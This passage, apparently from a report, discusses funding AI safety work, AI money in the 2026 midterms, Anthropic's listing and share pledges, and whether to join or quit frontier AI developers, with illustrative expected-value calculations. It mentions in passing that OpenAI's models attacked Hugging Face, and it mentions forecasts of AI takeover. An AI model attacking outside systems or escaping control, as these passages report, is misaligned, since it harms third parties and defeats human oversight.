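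Tallinn now funds attempts to restrain the industry he helped finance. According to Manifund, his priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches. He is providing $34 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round this year.

### Where another million would help

Donations are replaceable too. Suppose an evaluator needs $10 million and Coefficient plans to cover whatever other people don't. If a donor gives the evaluator $1 million, Coefficient gives it $1 million less and spends that money on the next project on its list. The donor has in effect paid for that next project, which she may never have heard of. A small donor therefore does the most good where the largest funders can't give, won't give or haven't looked.

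Past grants give some idea of what each kind of work can achieve.

| Use | Funded example | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Coefficient gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025 | Redwood helped investigate the Hugging Face breach |
| Policy groups | Open Philanthropy gave $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Its former staff helped design the 2022 chip controls |
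| Support for whistleblowers | Berlin's GTR Foundation funds the AI Whistleblower Initiative | None that outsiders can measure |
| Journalism | The Rockefeller Foundation helped Vox start its Future Perfect section in 2018 | Its reporting led OpenAI to drop its exit agreements in 2024 |
| Salaries for people changing careers | Halcyon Futures offers grants of up to $500,000 | It counts 200 career changes, not all by developers' staff |
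| Verification | The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers $5 million to $20 million for inspections between rival labs | The prize was still open in November |

Redwood shows why it helps to fund evaluators early. OpenAI needed investigators within weeks of the breach, and nobody can build a research team that quickly. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that this kind of organisation "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger has an interest in believing this, but it is hard to name a company that would have paid for Redwood's early work. Coefficient has since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, so another donor's $1 million would add little.

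The policy grant probably had the largest effect on the race, whether good or bad, though the think tank shares responsibility for that effect with the officials who adopted the idea.

One investigation changed OpenAI's practice within days, but most articles change nothing, so journalism costs more per result than that case suggests. If a reporter costs $200,000 a year and it takes 50 years of reporting to produce one such result, each result costs $10 million. Legal support is harder to judge, because a lawyer's best work may be on a dispute the public never hears about. A donor has to rely on the lawyers' experience and on what clients are willing to say in private.

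Grants can make it easier to leave a developer, but they can't match its pay. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers career-changers up to $200,000 and decides in 12 days on average. On the earlier estimates, losing an average researcher slows a developer by less than an hour a year, so the grant is worthwhile only if the researcher does something useful next. Coefficient hopes to support such work with its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, an alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution is too new to have shown results.

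Verification may be the best use of an extra $1 million. Pacing agreements depend on it, and a company gains little by paying for inspections that its rivals don't accept. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million for the inspection prize, and will add one dollar for every two that others give, up to another $5 million. A prize costs donors nothing if nobody earns it, but it doesn't cover salaries while people work toward it. A grant could pay those salaries for a small team.

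### Money in the midterms

American charities may not support candidates, and private foundations may not earmark grants for lobbying. Individuals can do both, which gives them an advantage over most of the funders above. The largest sums in AI politics come from people and companies with a stake in the outcome.

Two networks of political committees did most of the AI-related political spending in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and Public First wants stricter rules. The fundraising figures in the table come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and the results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

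| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | OpenAI's Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The industry's higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Primaries attract fewer voters, and advertising can do more for little-known candidates.

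Even so, the biggest spender could lose. Public First spent $15 million to help Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI law, win a House primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost. Leading the Future's victory then provoked the backlash among OpenAI staff that led Brockman to drop a second $25 million gift. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, on the Republican senator Darline Graham. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

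Winning candidates don't always support the policies their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Public opinion probably mattered more than either network, since two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll thought AI would do more harm than good.

Public First's clearest gain is a few allies who understand AI. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly survived a primary with more than $1.6 million in support from the group. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI law, won a House seat. Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

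Suppose $3 million raised Wiener's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and having him in Congress raises the chance of a mandatory 60-day wait between models by 1 point. The money then added 0.05 points to the chance of such a law, or about 43 minutes of expected waiting per generation of models. The same $3 million could pay 15 policy specialists $200,000 each for a year. At the nine minutes per person estimated earlier, they would add more than two hours. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that donors should compare elections with less visible policy work before giving.

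Money from Anthropic also lets opponents of regulation describe stricter rules as a way for one company to hurt its rivals, and it gives Public First a reason to be less critical of bills that Anthropic drafts. A donor with no connection to any developer could help more by paying for an independent campaign than by giving to Public First.

### The fortunes from Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold its first public shares on 18 November 2026 at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78. The shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day and closed 17 per cent higher. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in total, including $26 billion from private placements with companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The closing price valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion, according to The Irish Times'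 *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares to charity. At $83 a share, the pledges are worth about $113 billion, roughly 60 times what AI safety funders expect to give this year. But Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026) notes that the pledges aren't binding and that the founders haven't named recipients or dates. Lake's *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (2026) notes that Clark can revoke his pledge. So far the founders have sold about 23 million shares, between 1 and 2 per cent of their holdings.

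About half of Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares to charity through a scheme in which the company matches their pledges, according to *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* in The New Indian Express.

If stockholders approve the new fund, it would be worth $65 billion at the first day's closing price. The board may add another 2 per cent of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests using the money for large gifts to non-profits or for direct payments, perhaps to workers affected by AI, and rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. In the reply to Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei cites the fund as one of the costly things Anthropic has done for the public. The fund costs shareholders money, but it doesn't slow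 Anthropic down, and a wholly owned subsidiary will hold the money. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not explained by October who would govern the fund.

Jacob Coxon's pledge is much smaller but may affect how people respond to his warnings. When he resigned from Anthropic, he kept the shares he had earned at OpenAI. At a Stanford event in November, a professor asked why he hadn't given them up. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered, and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He said he would donate the money if he thought that would change anything. Later that month, Mowshowitz reported that Coxon had pledged to donate it. Coxon hadn't disclosed what the shares were worth, and he has apparently not named a recipient. He was probably right that the sum would be trivial compared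 with the companies' budgets. But $1 million would pay for five of BlueDot's largest career grants, and giving up the shares would remove an easy reason to dismiss what he says.

### Can a developer's shares pay for its critics?

If a donor holds $20 billion of Anthropic shares and pays for a campaign that lowers their price by 10 per cent, she loses $2 billion. That is more than AI safety funders expect to give this year. Even a sincere donor might then prefer to fund technical research rather than a campaign for strict limits on the speed of AI development. Groups that hope for her money might make the same choice without being asked.

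The problem will grow if new gifts arrive as expected. Berger told Smith that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI might lead to roughly $40 billion a year in donations, based on an outside estimate of $370 billion in new charitable assets. If 5 per cent of that went to AI safety, the field's budget would more than double. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that Redwood, which investigated OpenAI's agents, relies on a funder whose next wave of money depends on those listings.

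Many existing funders have ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz and the non-profit now called Macroscopic joined Tallinn in Anthropic's first funding round. Berger says that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but Karnofsky, who co-founded it, now works at Anthropic and is married to one of the founders who made the pledge. Coefficient depends less on Moskovitz and Tuna than it used to. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from other donors, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, and it is looking for more.

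Some funders have taken precautions against conflicts of interest. When Coefficient invests in an AI or biosecurity company, it now gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its own budget doesn't depend on the company's success. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, so it doesn't have to worry about offending them as donors. Coefficient's rule doesn't address that problem, but Astralis's policy means turning away what may soon be the largest source of money in the field.

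Tallinn's grants show that an investor in AI companies can fund people who want to restrain them. Anthropic's founders would provide a better test of the new money if they funded a group that then opposed Anthropic's draft bill or investigated one of the company's failures. Donors can make such criticism more likely by selling their shares before they give and by paying several years of a grant in advance. A group that already has the money can publish an unwelcome report without risking next year's salaries. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's new fund are poorly placed to support such work, because the wealth of each rises and falls with the value of the company it would need to criticise.

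### Earning to give at a developer

Some people might take a well-paid job at a frontier developer to donate their pay to AI safety. On the earlier estimates, an average researcher who adds half a job speeds up a field of four equal developers by about 33 minutes a year, if her employer's rivals get half the benefit of her ideas. Her donations would have to do enough good to make up for this speedup.

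Nobody knows how much good AI safety grants do, so the calculation needs an assumption. If this year's $1.85 billion does as much good as delaying the whole field by a month, each $1 million is equivalent to about 24 minutes of delay, and she has to give $1.4 million a year to break even.

| This year's giving is as valuable as a delay of | She breaks even by giving |
|---|---|
| One week | $6 million a year |
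| One month | $1.4 million a year |
| Three months | $460,000 a year |

An early Anthropic employee with tens of millions of dollars in shares could meet any of these targets for several years. A recruit who joins now, after most of the rise in the share price, probably can't. If she earns $1 million and gives away half, she breaks even only under the most generous assumption.

The comparison with other jobs weakens her case. Suppose a trading firm would pay her $800,000 and she would give half too. The developer's job then adds only $100,000 a year to her donations, which falls short of every target in the table. The person she displaces might also have donated, since about half of Anthropic's staff do. If the founders honour their pledges, the field may soon have more money than it can spend well, so each extra dollar will achieve less than the average dollar does now. Anthropic's matching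 scheme helps her case, but it would have to multiply that extra $100,000 several times.

Earning to give at a developer is therefore hard to defend for an ordinary capabilities researcher. It is easier to defend for an accountant or a security engineer, whose work speeds up the race less. Someone whose shares have already vested can donate them whether or not she stays, so donating them is not a reason to stay.

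## How can someone weigh joining, staying, leaving and the alternatives?

People who agree that the AI race is dangerous give opposite advice about jobs. In autumn 2026, some told all worried employees to quit, while others asked them to stay because a careful company would need them later. Whether to accept a capabilities job depends mostly on how much good the employer would do with a longer lead, while the choice about a safety job depends more on who would take it instead.

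### The argument over quitting

Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, started the argument with a post called "Against SURA". SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is his name for the view that companies, employees and countries that take the danger seriously should stop building frontier AI now, even if they expect everyone else to carry on. For employees this means quitting, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their company is better than its rivals.

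Alexander divides the ways of surviving advanced AI into a global pause (Plan A) and everything else (Plan C). *Contra Scott on SURA*, by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026), describes a Plan C in which companies that take alignment seriously race ahead of those that don't. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the leading companies agree on a pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up. This plan needs people inside the leading companies who understand alignment and care about it, and a successful campaign for resignations would remove them.

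Zvi, who disagrees with Alexander, broke his argument into separate claims and answered each one.

| Alexander's claim | Is it empirical? | Zvi's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of the hope lies in Plan C | Mostly | True, and his strongest point |
| Many actions that make a pause likelier hurt Plan C | Yes | True in general, but often false of particular actions |
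| Calls to quit hurt Plan C | Yes | True if everyone obeyed them; unclear if a few people do |
| Calls to quit make even a pause less likely | Yes | Probably false |
| People should support a pause and prepare for Plan C | No, this is a judgement about strategy | True for the world as a whole, but not for every person |
| Plan C has a fair chance of success | Yes | Very uncertain |
| Racing to superintelligence isn't wrong in itself | No, this is a moral claim | It seems wrong, though someone might still have to do it |

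Most of these claims are empirical, but many are predictions that nobody can test before an employee has to decide. She can still work out how much they matter. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a global pause, and humanity's chance of survival is 95 per cent with a pause and 70 per cent under Plan C without one. The overall chance of survival is then 75 per cent, which matches Alexander's estimate of a 25 per cent risk of doom. Each percentage point that resignations add to the chance of a pause raises the chance of survival by a quarter of a point, enough to offset a loss of about 0.3 points in Plan C's chance of success. If Plan C's chance of success is 20 per cent instead of 70, the same extra point offsets a loss of about 0.9 points.

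Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless has much more reason to quit than an optimist does. Alexander told Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, that a really good version of Plan C would work at least 90 per cent of the time. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect a company to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. CA23 doubts that Anthropic will have even a month, but grants that its strategy is one of the few complete plans anyone has for getting through the danger. CA23 describes that strategy as ending with a gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive use of AI that ends the danger from everyone else's AI.

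Zvi thinks resignations obviously work when people raise the alarm as they leave. There is evidence that such resignations change what colleagues and the public are willing to say, but little so far that resignations alone slow development. Alexander seems to accept part of Zvi's view. In a later post on Astral Codex Ten, he advises people who have decided to quit to "make a splash", as Jacob Coxon did, and adds that they could first use the threat of leaving to ask for something they want. Zvi thinks the two sides differ less in practice than they appear to.

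They disagree more about who has to justify themselves. Zvi thinks a person needs "a damn good reason" to keep building something that might kill everyone, and that stopping is the obvious thing to do. Alexander compared working on frontier AI to using it, since customers also support the companies. Zvi rejects the comparison because a customer's money contributes very little, while an engineer is building the product. His objection seems right, and it fits the earlier discussion of complicity, in which blame depends partly on how central a person's contribution is.

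Vitalik objects to Plan C itself because it has the same structure as the nationalist case for racing, which holds that powerful AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so we should get there first. He applies a principle from Alexander's own older essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test because every group of developers can believe that it is the careful one. Sharma and Monalisa make a similar point in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, writing that each competitor can consider itself responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible.

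Alexander answered that he favours bargaining too. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that his first choice is a pause by every government and his second a pause among the most safety-minded companies. This answers the charge that he wants a race, but Vitalik's objection still has some force, because a rival that expects a company to race if talks fail has less reason to trust that company during the talks.

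The strongest alternative to both positions may be a pause that ends if nobody else joins. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of stopping alone. In Irving's version, a developer stops its frontier training runs and decides for itself what the pause covers, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with its rivals. It starts training again if they don't pause too. Meanwhile, it moves the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them, so it would keep the people Plan C needs. Alexander's objection would then have to rest on the lead the developer might lose while it waited.

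Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if others do. They would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing, and he thinks companies seldom do that. His proposal gives a worried employee something specific to ask for before she decides whether to leave.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

The career advice organization 80,000 Hours thinks working at a frontier AI company is the best option for some of its readers and extremely harmful for others, depending mainly on the role.

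It favours technical safety research, information security, some work on AI governance, and designing policies for when a company may release a model. These roles are hard to fill, and a person can reduce risk in them even if her employer makes the world more dangerous overall. It warns against work whose main effect is to bring transformative AI closer. It ranks training ever larger models as the work that speeds up progress most, followed by better model designs and better data. Marketing, sales and fundraising involve no research, but the warning can still apply to them because they help the company grow.

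80,000 Hours calls this a reasonable rule of thumb rather than an absolute ban. Someone might accept a role that speeds up AI slightly if it reduces risk by more than the speedup adds, or if they have good reason to think the employer is unusually responsible. The organisation asks applicants to investigate the company's leaders and record for themselves, talk the decision over with others, keep checking after they join whether their work is harmful, and be willing to leave if it is. It lists the stress of this checking as a disadvantage of the job.

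80,000 Hours bases its advice on three surveys of people it considers experts. The first asked whether readers should be open to roles that advance AI capabilities, and the other two were follow-ups. Surveys like these can reveal good arguments and show where informed people disagree, but they can't measure how much a role helps or harms. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many of the considerations are still highly debated.

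The main text of 80,000 Hours' guidance dates from June 2023, with a substantial update in August 2024. It therefore predates several events that matter to an applicant, including Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause and OpenAI's models attacking Hugging Face. When the guidance was written, 80,000 Hours thought that the companies might build general AI "potentially in the next few decades". In 2025 it made helping the world through the arrival of general AI its main focus, partly because its staff thought this could happen by 2030. The guidance on which roles to take still holds up because it depends on the daily work, but the advice on how long to spend preparing is more dated.

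### How much good does a job have to do?

A job that speeds up AI is worth taking only if it reduces risk by more than the speed-up adds. If r is the amount by which a year's delay would cut the risk of catastrophe,

added risk = (hours of speed-up ÷ 8,760) × r.

Suppose r is 2 percentage points. An average researcher who saves 1.75 hours a year, the earlier estimate for a developer with 2,000 technical staff, then adds

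(1.75 ÷ 8,760) × 2% ≈ 4 in a million

to the risk, if the whole field moves forward by that much. This sounds negligible, but if the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, it would amount to 32,000 expected deaths for each year she worked. Her job has to cut the risk by more than 4 in a million a year to break even.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Speed-up per year | Added risk per million |
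|---|---|---|
| Average researcher | 1.75 hours | 4 |
| Junior researcher worth a quarter of the average | 26 minutes | 1 |
| Average researcher who adds only half a job | 53 minutes | 2 |
| Manager who gets 1 per cent more from the chips | 53 hours | 120 |
| Someone worth 100 average researchers | 1 week | 400 |
| A year's delay cuts risk by only 0.2 points | 1.75 hours | 0.4 |
| 70 per cent chance that delay cuts risk by 2 points, 30 per cent that it adds 1 point | 1.75 hours | 2.2 |
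| A year's delay adds 0.5 points to the risk | 1.75 hours | −1 |

Seniority changes the answer most. A senior manager needs a far larger safety benefit to justify her job, but she can also do far more good. If she has a one-in-five chance of stopping a release that would have added 0.1 percentage points to the risk, she reduces the risk by an expected 200 in a million, which outweighs a year of better chip use. A junior engineer has almost no chance of stopping a release, so she should judge her job by the work she would be hired to do.

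The last two rows are for people who doubt that delay helps, perhaps because of the hardware overhang described earlier or because a less careful company might take the lead. Such doubts reduce the estimated harm from joining, but the harm disappears only when they are about as strong as the hopes for delay. If they are stronger still, speeding up becomes a benefit. For someone who thinks delay is twice as likely to help as to do an equal amount of harm, the estimated harm from joining is still 1.3 in a million.

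If 2,000 people work on safety and a year of their work cuts the risk by 1 percentage point in total, each lowers it by an average of 5 in a million. An alignment researcher who speeds up her employer a fifth as much as a capabilities researcher adds only 0.8 in a million to the risk, so she does much more good than harm. A capabilities researcher who spends a tenth of her time on safety lowers the risk by 0.5 in a million, but the rest of her work adds 3.6 in a million, so on these numbers her safety work is far from enough to justify the job.

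Her effect on rivals can make the overall result better or worse. In the earlier example of four equal developers, where each rival gets half the benefit of her ideas, an average researcher speeds up the field by 1.1 hours a year, which raises the risk by 2.5 in a million, and adds 0.9 hours to her employer's lead. If her employer is the most careful developer and uses its lead for safety work, the longer lead reduces the risk. This reduction outweighs the increase if an extra month of lead cuts the risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points. If she joins a less careful company instead, she may shorten the careful one's lead, which raises the risk further.

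A job that does more good than harm is better than doing nothing, but it may be worse than another available job. Someone who could reduce the risk by 5 in a million at an independent evaluator should turn down a developer's offer if she could reduce it by only 3 in a million there. The most useful comparison is therefore between two jobs she could actually get.

### An engineer with a pretraining offer

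An experienced engineer has been offered a pretraining job by the developer she considers the most careful. She gets as much done as five average researchers, and the company has been trying to fill the post for months, so nearly all the work she did there would otherwise not get done. Under the assumptions about leaks above, she would speed up the field by 5.5 hours a year, which adds about 13 in a million to the risk, and lengthen the company's lead by 4.4 hours.

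If a month of extra lead would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, her 4.4 hours would cut it by 30 in a million, and she should probably accept. If a month would cut the risk by only 0.1 points, her hours would cut it by 6 in a million, and she should decline. Her decision therefore depends on how well the company would use a longer lead, which is what Alexander and his critics disagree about on a larger scale.

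Someone deciding whether to work at an AI company can look for evidence that it would use its lead for safety. A company that has already held back a finished model is more likely to do so than one that has always released as soon as it could. They should also ask what the company would do if a rival were three weeks behind. If it would keep going, a few more hours of lead are worth little.

She shouldn't count on changing her colleagues' minds, but she can ask whether the company would hire her for its security team instead. Much of an experienced engineer's skill would carry over, and her decision would depend far less on how the company used its lead.

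### An alignment researcher with two offers

An alignment researcher has offers from a developer and from a government AI institute. Better models and more computing power at the developer would let her research cut the risk by 10 in a million a year, compared with 6 in a million at the institute.

However, the developer has many strong applicants, and the next one would achieve 8 in a million. She would add only 2 by taking the job, and the extra usefulness of the developer's products would subtract perhaps 0.5, leaving 1.5. The institute pays less and has trouble recruiting. Its next candidate would achieve 3 in a million, so she would add 3 by going there. She should choose the institute, although she would do better research at the developer.

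A different assumption about the quality of the developer's next candidate could reverse the conclusion. If the developer would otherwise leave the post empty, she would add 9.5 in a million there and should take that job instead. She can find out by asking each employer how long the post has been open and what will happen to the project if she says no. A manager may exaggerate how badly the team needs her, so an eight-month vacancy is better evidence than the manager's praise.

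Her skills may remain scarce for longer than an ordinary engineer's. Zvi reports in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If AI learns to do capabilities research before safety research, human alignment researchers will matter more as the race speeds up. That strengthens the case for both of her offers, and it gives alignment staff already at a company a reason to hesitate before quitting without a plan for continuing their work.

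### An employee with unvested shares

An average capabilities researcher has come to believe that her work does harm. Shares worth $2 million will vest over the next year if she stays. She plans to donate all of them to AI safety and then resign publicly.

If she adds half a job's worth of work and her ideas leak as before, another year of her work brings powerful AI about 33 minutes closer. The middle assumption from the discussion of giving treats a year's AI safety grants as equal to a month's delay, so donating $2 million is worth about 47 minutes of delay. Staying for the money therefore seems to do slightly more good than harm.

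But suppose that resigning now with a public warning would also raise the chance of a one-month slowdown across the field by 0.1 percentage points, an expected slowdown of 44 minutes. If her warning would have the same effect next year, she loses nothing by saving it. If it would have no effect by then, she loses 33 + 44 = 77 minutes by waiting and gains only 47, so she should leave now. Her choice therefore depends on whether anyone will still need to listen to her in a year, when AI may already be replacing researchers.

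Giving up the shares may also make her warning more believable, as it probably did for Coxon. The calculation also assumes that she will donate everything. If she keeps half, her donation is worth 24 minutes, and she does more harm than good by staying, even if her warning keeps its value.

If her employer agrees, moving to safety or security work would be better than either staying in her current role or leaving at once. She can ask for the transfer and say that she will resign if the answer is no. The move would end most of the harm while her shares continued to vest. If her employer refused, she would lose little, because she was prepared to leave anyway, and she would have something specific to tell the public.

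### When the job changes your mind

These calculations depend on the judgement of the person doing them, and a job can change that judgement. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted advised against working at frontier companies because they worried that new employees would adopt their colleagues' views merely by spending time with them. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal of views is unlikely at companies whose leaders take the risks somewhat seriously, but it still advises applicants to allow for a gradual shift.

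Colleagues can also change someone's mind with good arguments, and it is hard for that person to tell whether she has learned something or just conformed. If nine in ten people come to approve of their employer within two years, wherever they work, a researcher's approval by then is almost no evidence that her employer is good. People also can't all be right in expecting to influence their colleagues more than their colleagues influence them, since any influence one person has is influence someone else receives.

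Status makes the problem worse. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a post on LessWrong, describes people who want the prestige of building superintelligence and persuade themselves that they must build it first because they would do so most safely. Other people hold the same belief sincerely. Because the two groups mix, the sincere believers also become reluctant to support alternatives to racing, even by signing a public statement. The post acknowledges that this is oversimplified and that most people fall somewhere in between. Even so, an employee who says she wants a global pause but finds a reason to avoid every action that might help bring one about should wonder whether she still wants it.

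The best time for someone to set conditions for leaving is before she starts work, when the salary and friendships haven't yet affected her judgment. The conditions should be facts that an outsider could check. "I'll leave if the company uses a model internally after it fails the company's own safety test" is much harder to explain away than "I'll leave if the company stops caring about safety," which she could easily reinterpret later. She might also write down warning signs that would make her reconsider staying but not commit her to leaving, such as a safety team getting less computing power than managers had promised for two quarters in a row.

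In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. An employee who had written beforehand "I'll leave if that pledge goes" would at least have had to explain to herself why she was staying. Without the note, she could easily have decided that the pledge had never mattered much. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith went further and published his condition about freedom to write. A public condition is harder to forget, but a cautious employee could get much of the benefit by giving a sealed copy to a friend.

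Savings make it possible to act on the conditions. An engineer who takes home $550,000 a year and lives on $150,000 saves enough each year to cover more than two and a half years without work. If she spends $500,000, a year's savings last about five weeks, and needing to pay her mortgage may start to influence her opinion of the company. 80,000 Hours calls this trap "golden handcuffs". She should keep at least part of her savings out of her employer's shares, since a scandal that makes her want to leave could also lower their price.

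Friends outside the company can notice changes in an employee's views that her colleagues miss because they share them, and they will still be her friends if she resigns. If her partner, housemates and weekend plans all come from the company, she risks losing them along with her job.

Finally, she can set dates to review the decision, perhaps every six months, and ask whether she would apply for her job today. An outside friend with no shares in any developer should read the original conditions with her. If she wants to change one, she should write down the new evidence that justifies it. These precautions won't remove bias, and a determined person can get round all of them, but they take little effort and make it harder to drift for years without making a decision.

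### Is there time to build a career first?

Young people usually hear that they should build skills and connections before worrying about impact. 80,000 Hours calls these *career capital* and thinks they can matter more than direct impact early in a career, because a junior employee achieves little and has decades to use what she learns. It also thinks frontier companies are among the best places to gain them. If powerful AI arrives in a year or two, people starting out now will never use much of the career capital they acquire.

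After METR's November review of Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo made 2027 his baseline for an explosion in AI's ability to improve itself. According to Zvi, Paul Christiano sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Zvi agrees that people could lose control of AI in 2027, but thinks many people have changed their forecasts too much. He advises readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for life still looking mostly normal in 2029.

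A graduate can follow that advice by comparing two options. She could do policy work now and achieve one unit of good a year, or spend two years training at a developer and then achieve two units a year. If dangerous AI arrives in four years, both options will have achieved four units. Policy work now is better if it arrives sooner, and training first is better if it arrives later.

If she gives equal odds to one year and ten, she can expect 5.5 units from starting now and 8 from training first. Training first is better, despite a 50% chance that it will be worthless, because the long future gives her many more years to use her skills. But a year's work may matter more in the short future, since few people might be ready when dangerous AI arrives. If it is worth more than six times as much as a year's work in the long future, starting now is the better choice.

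Even then, she has to subtract the harm done by the training itself. Working in a capabilities role for two years speeds up the race and gives her colleagues time to change her views. She may also learn skills that AI can soon replace. A short course or a fellowship of a few months avoids most of these problems, and a job at an evaluator or a government institute lets her learn while doing useful work.

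Short timelines are a bad reason to use up savings or abandon a nearly finished degree. Someone who spends everything in 2027 because she expects the world to end may have no money in 2029, when she might need it to refuse a job she thinks is wrong.
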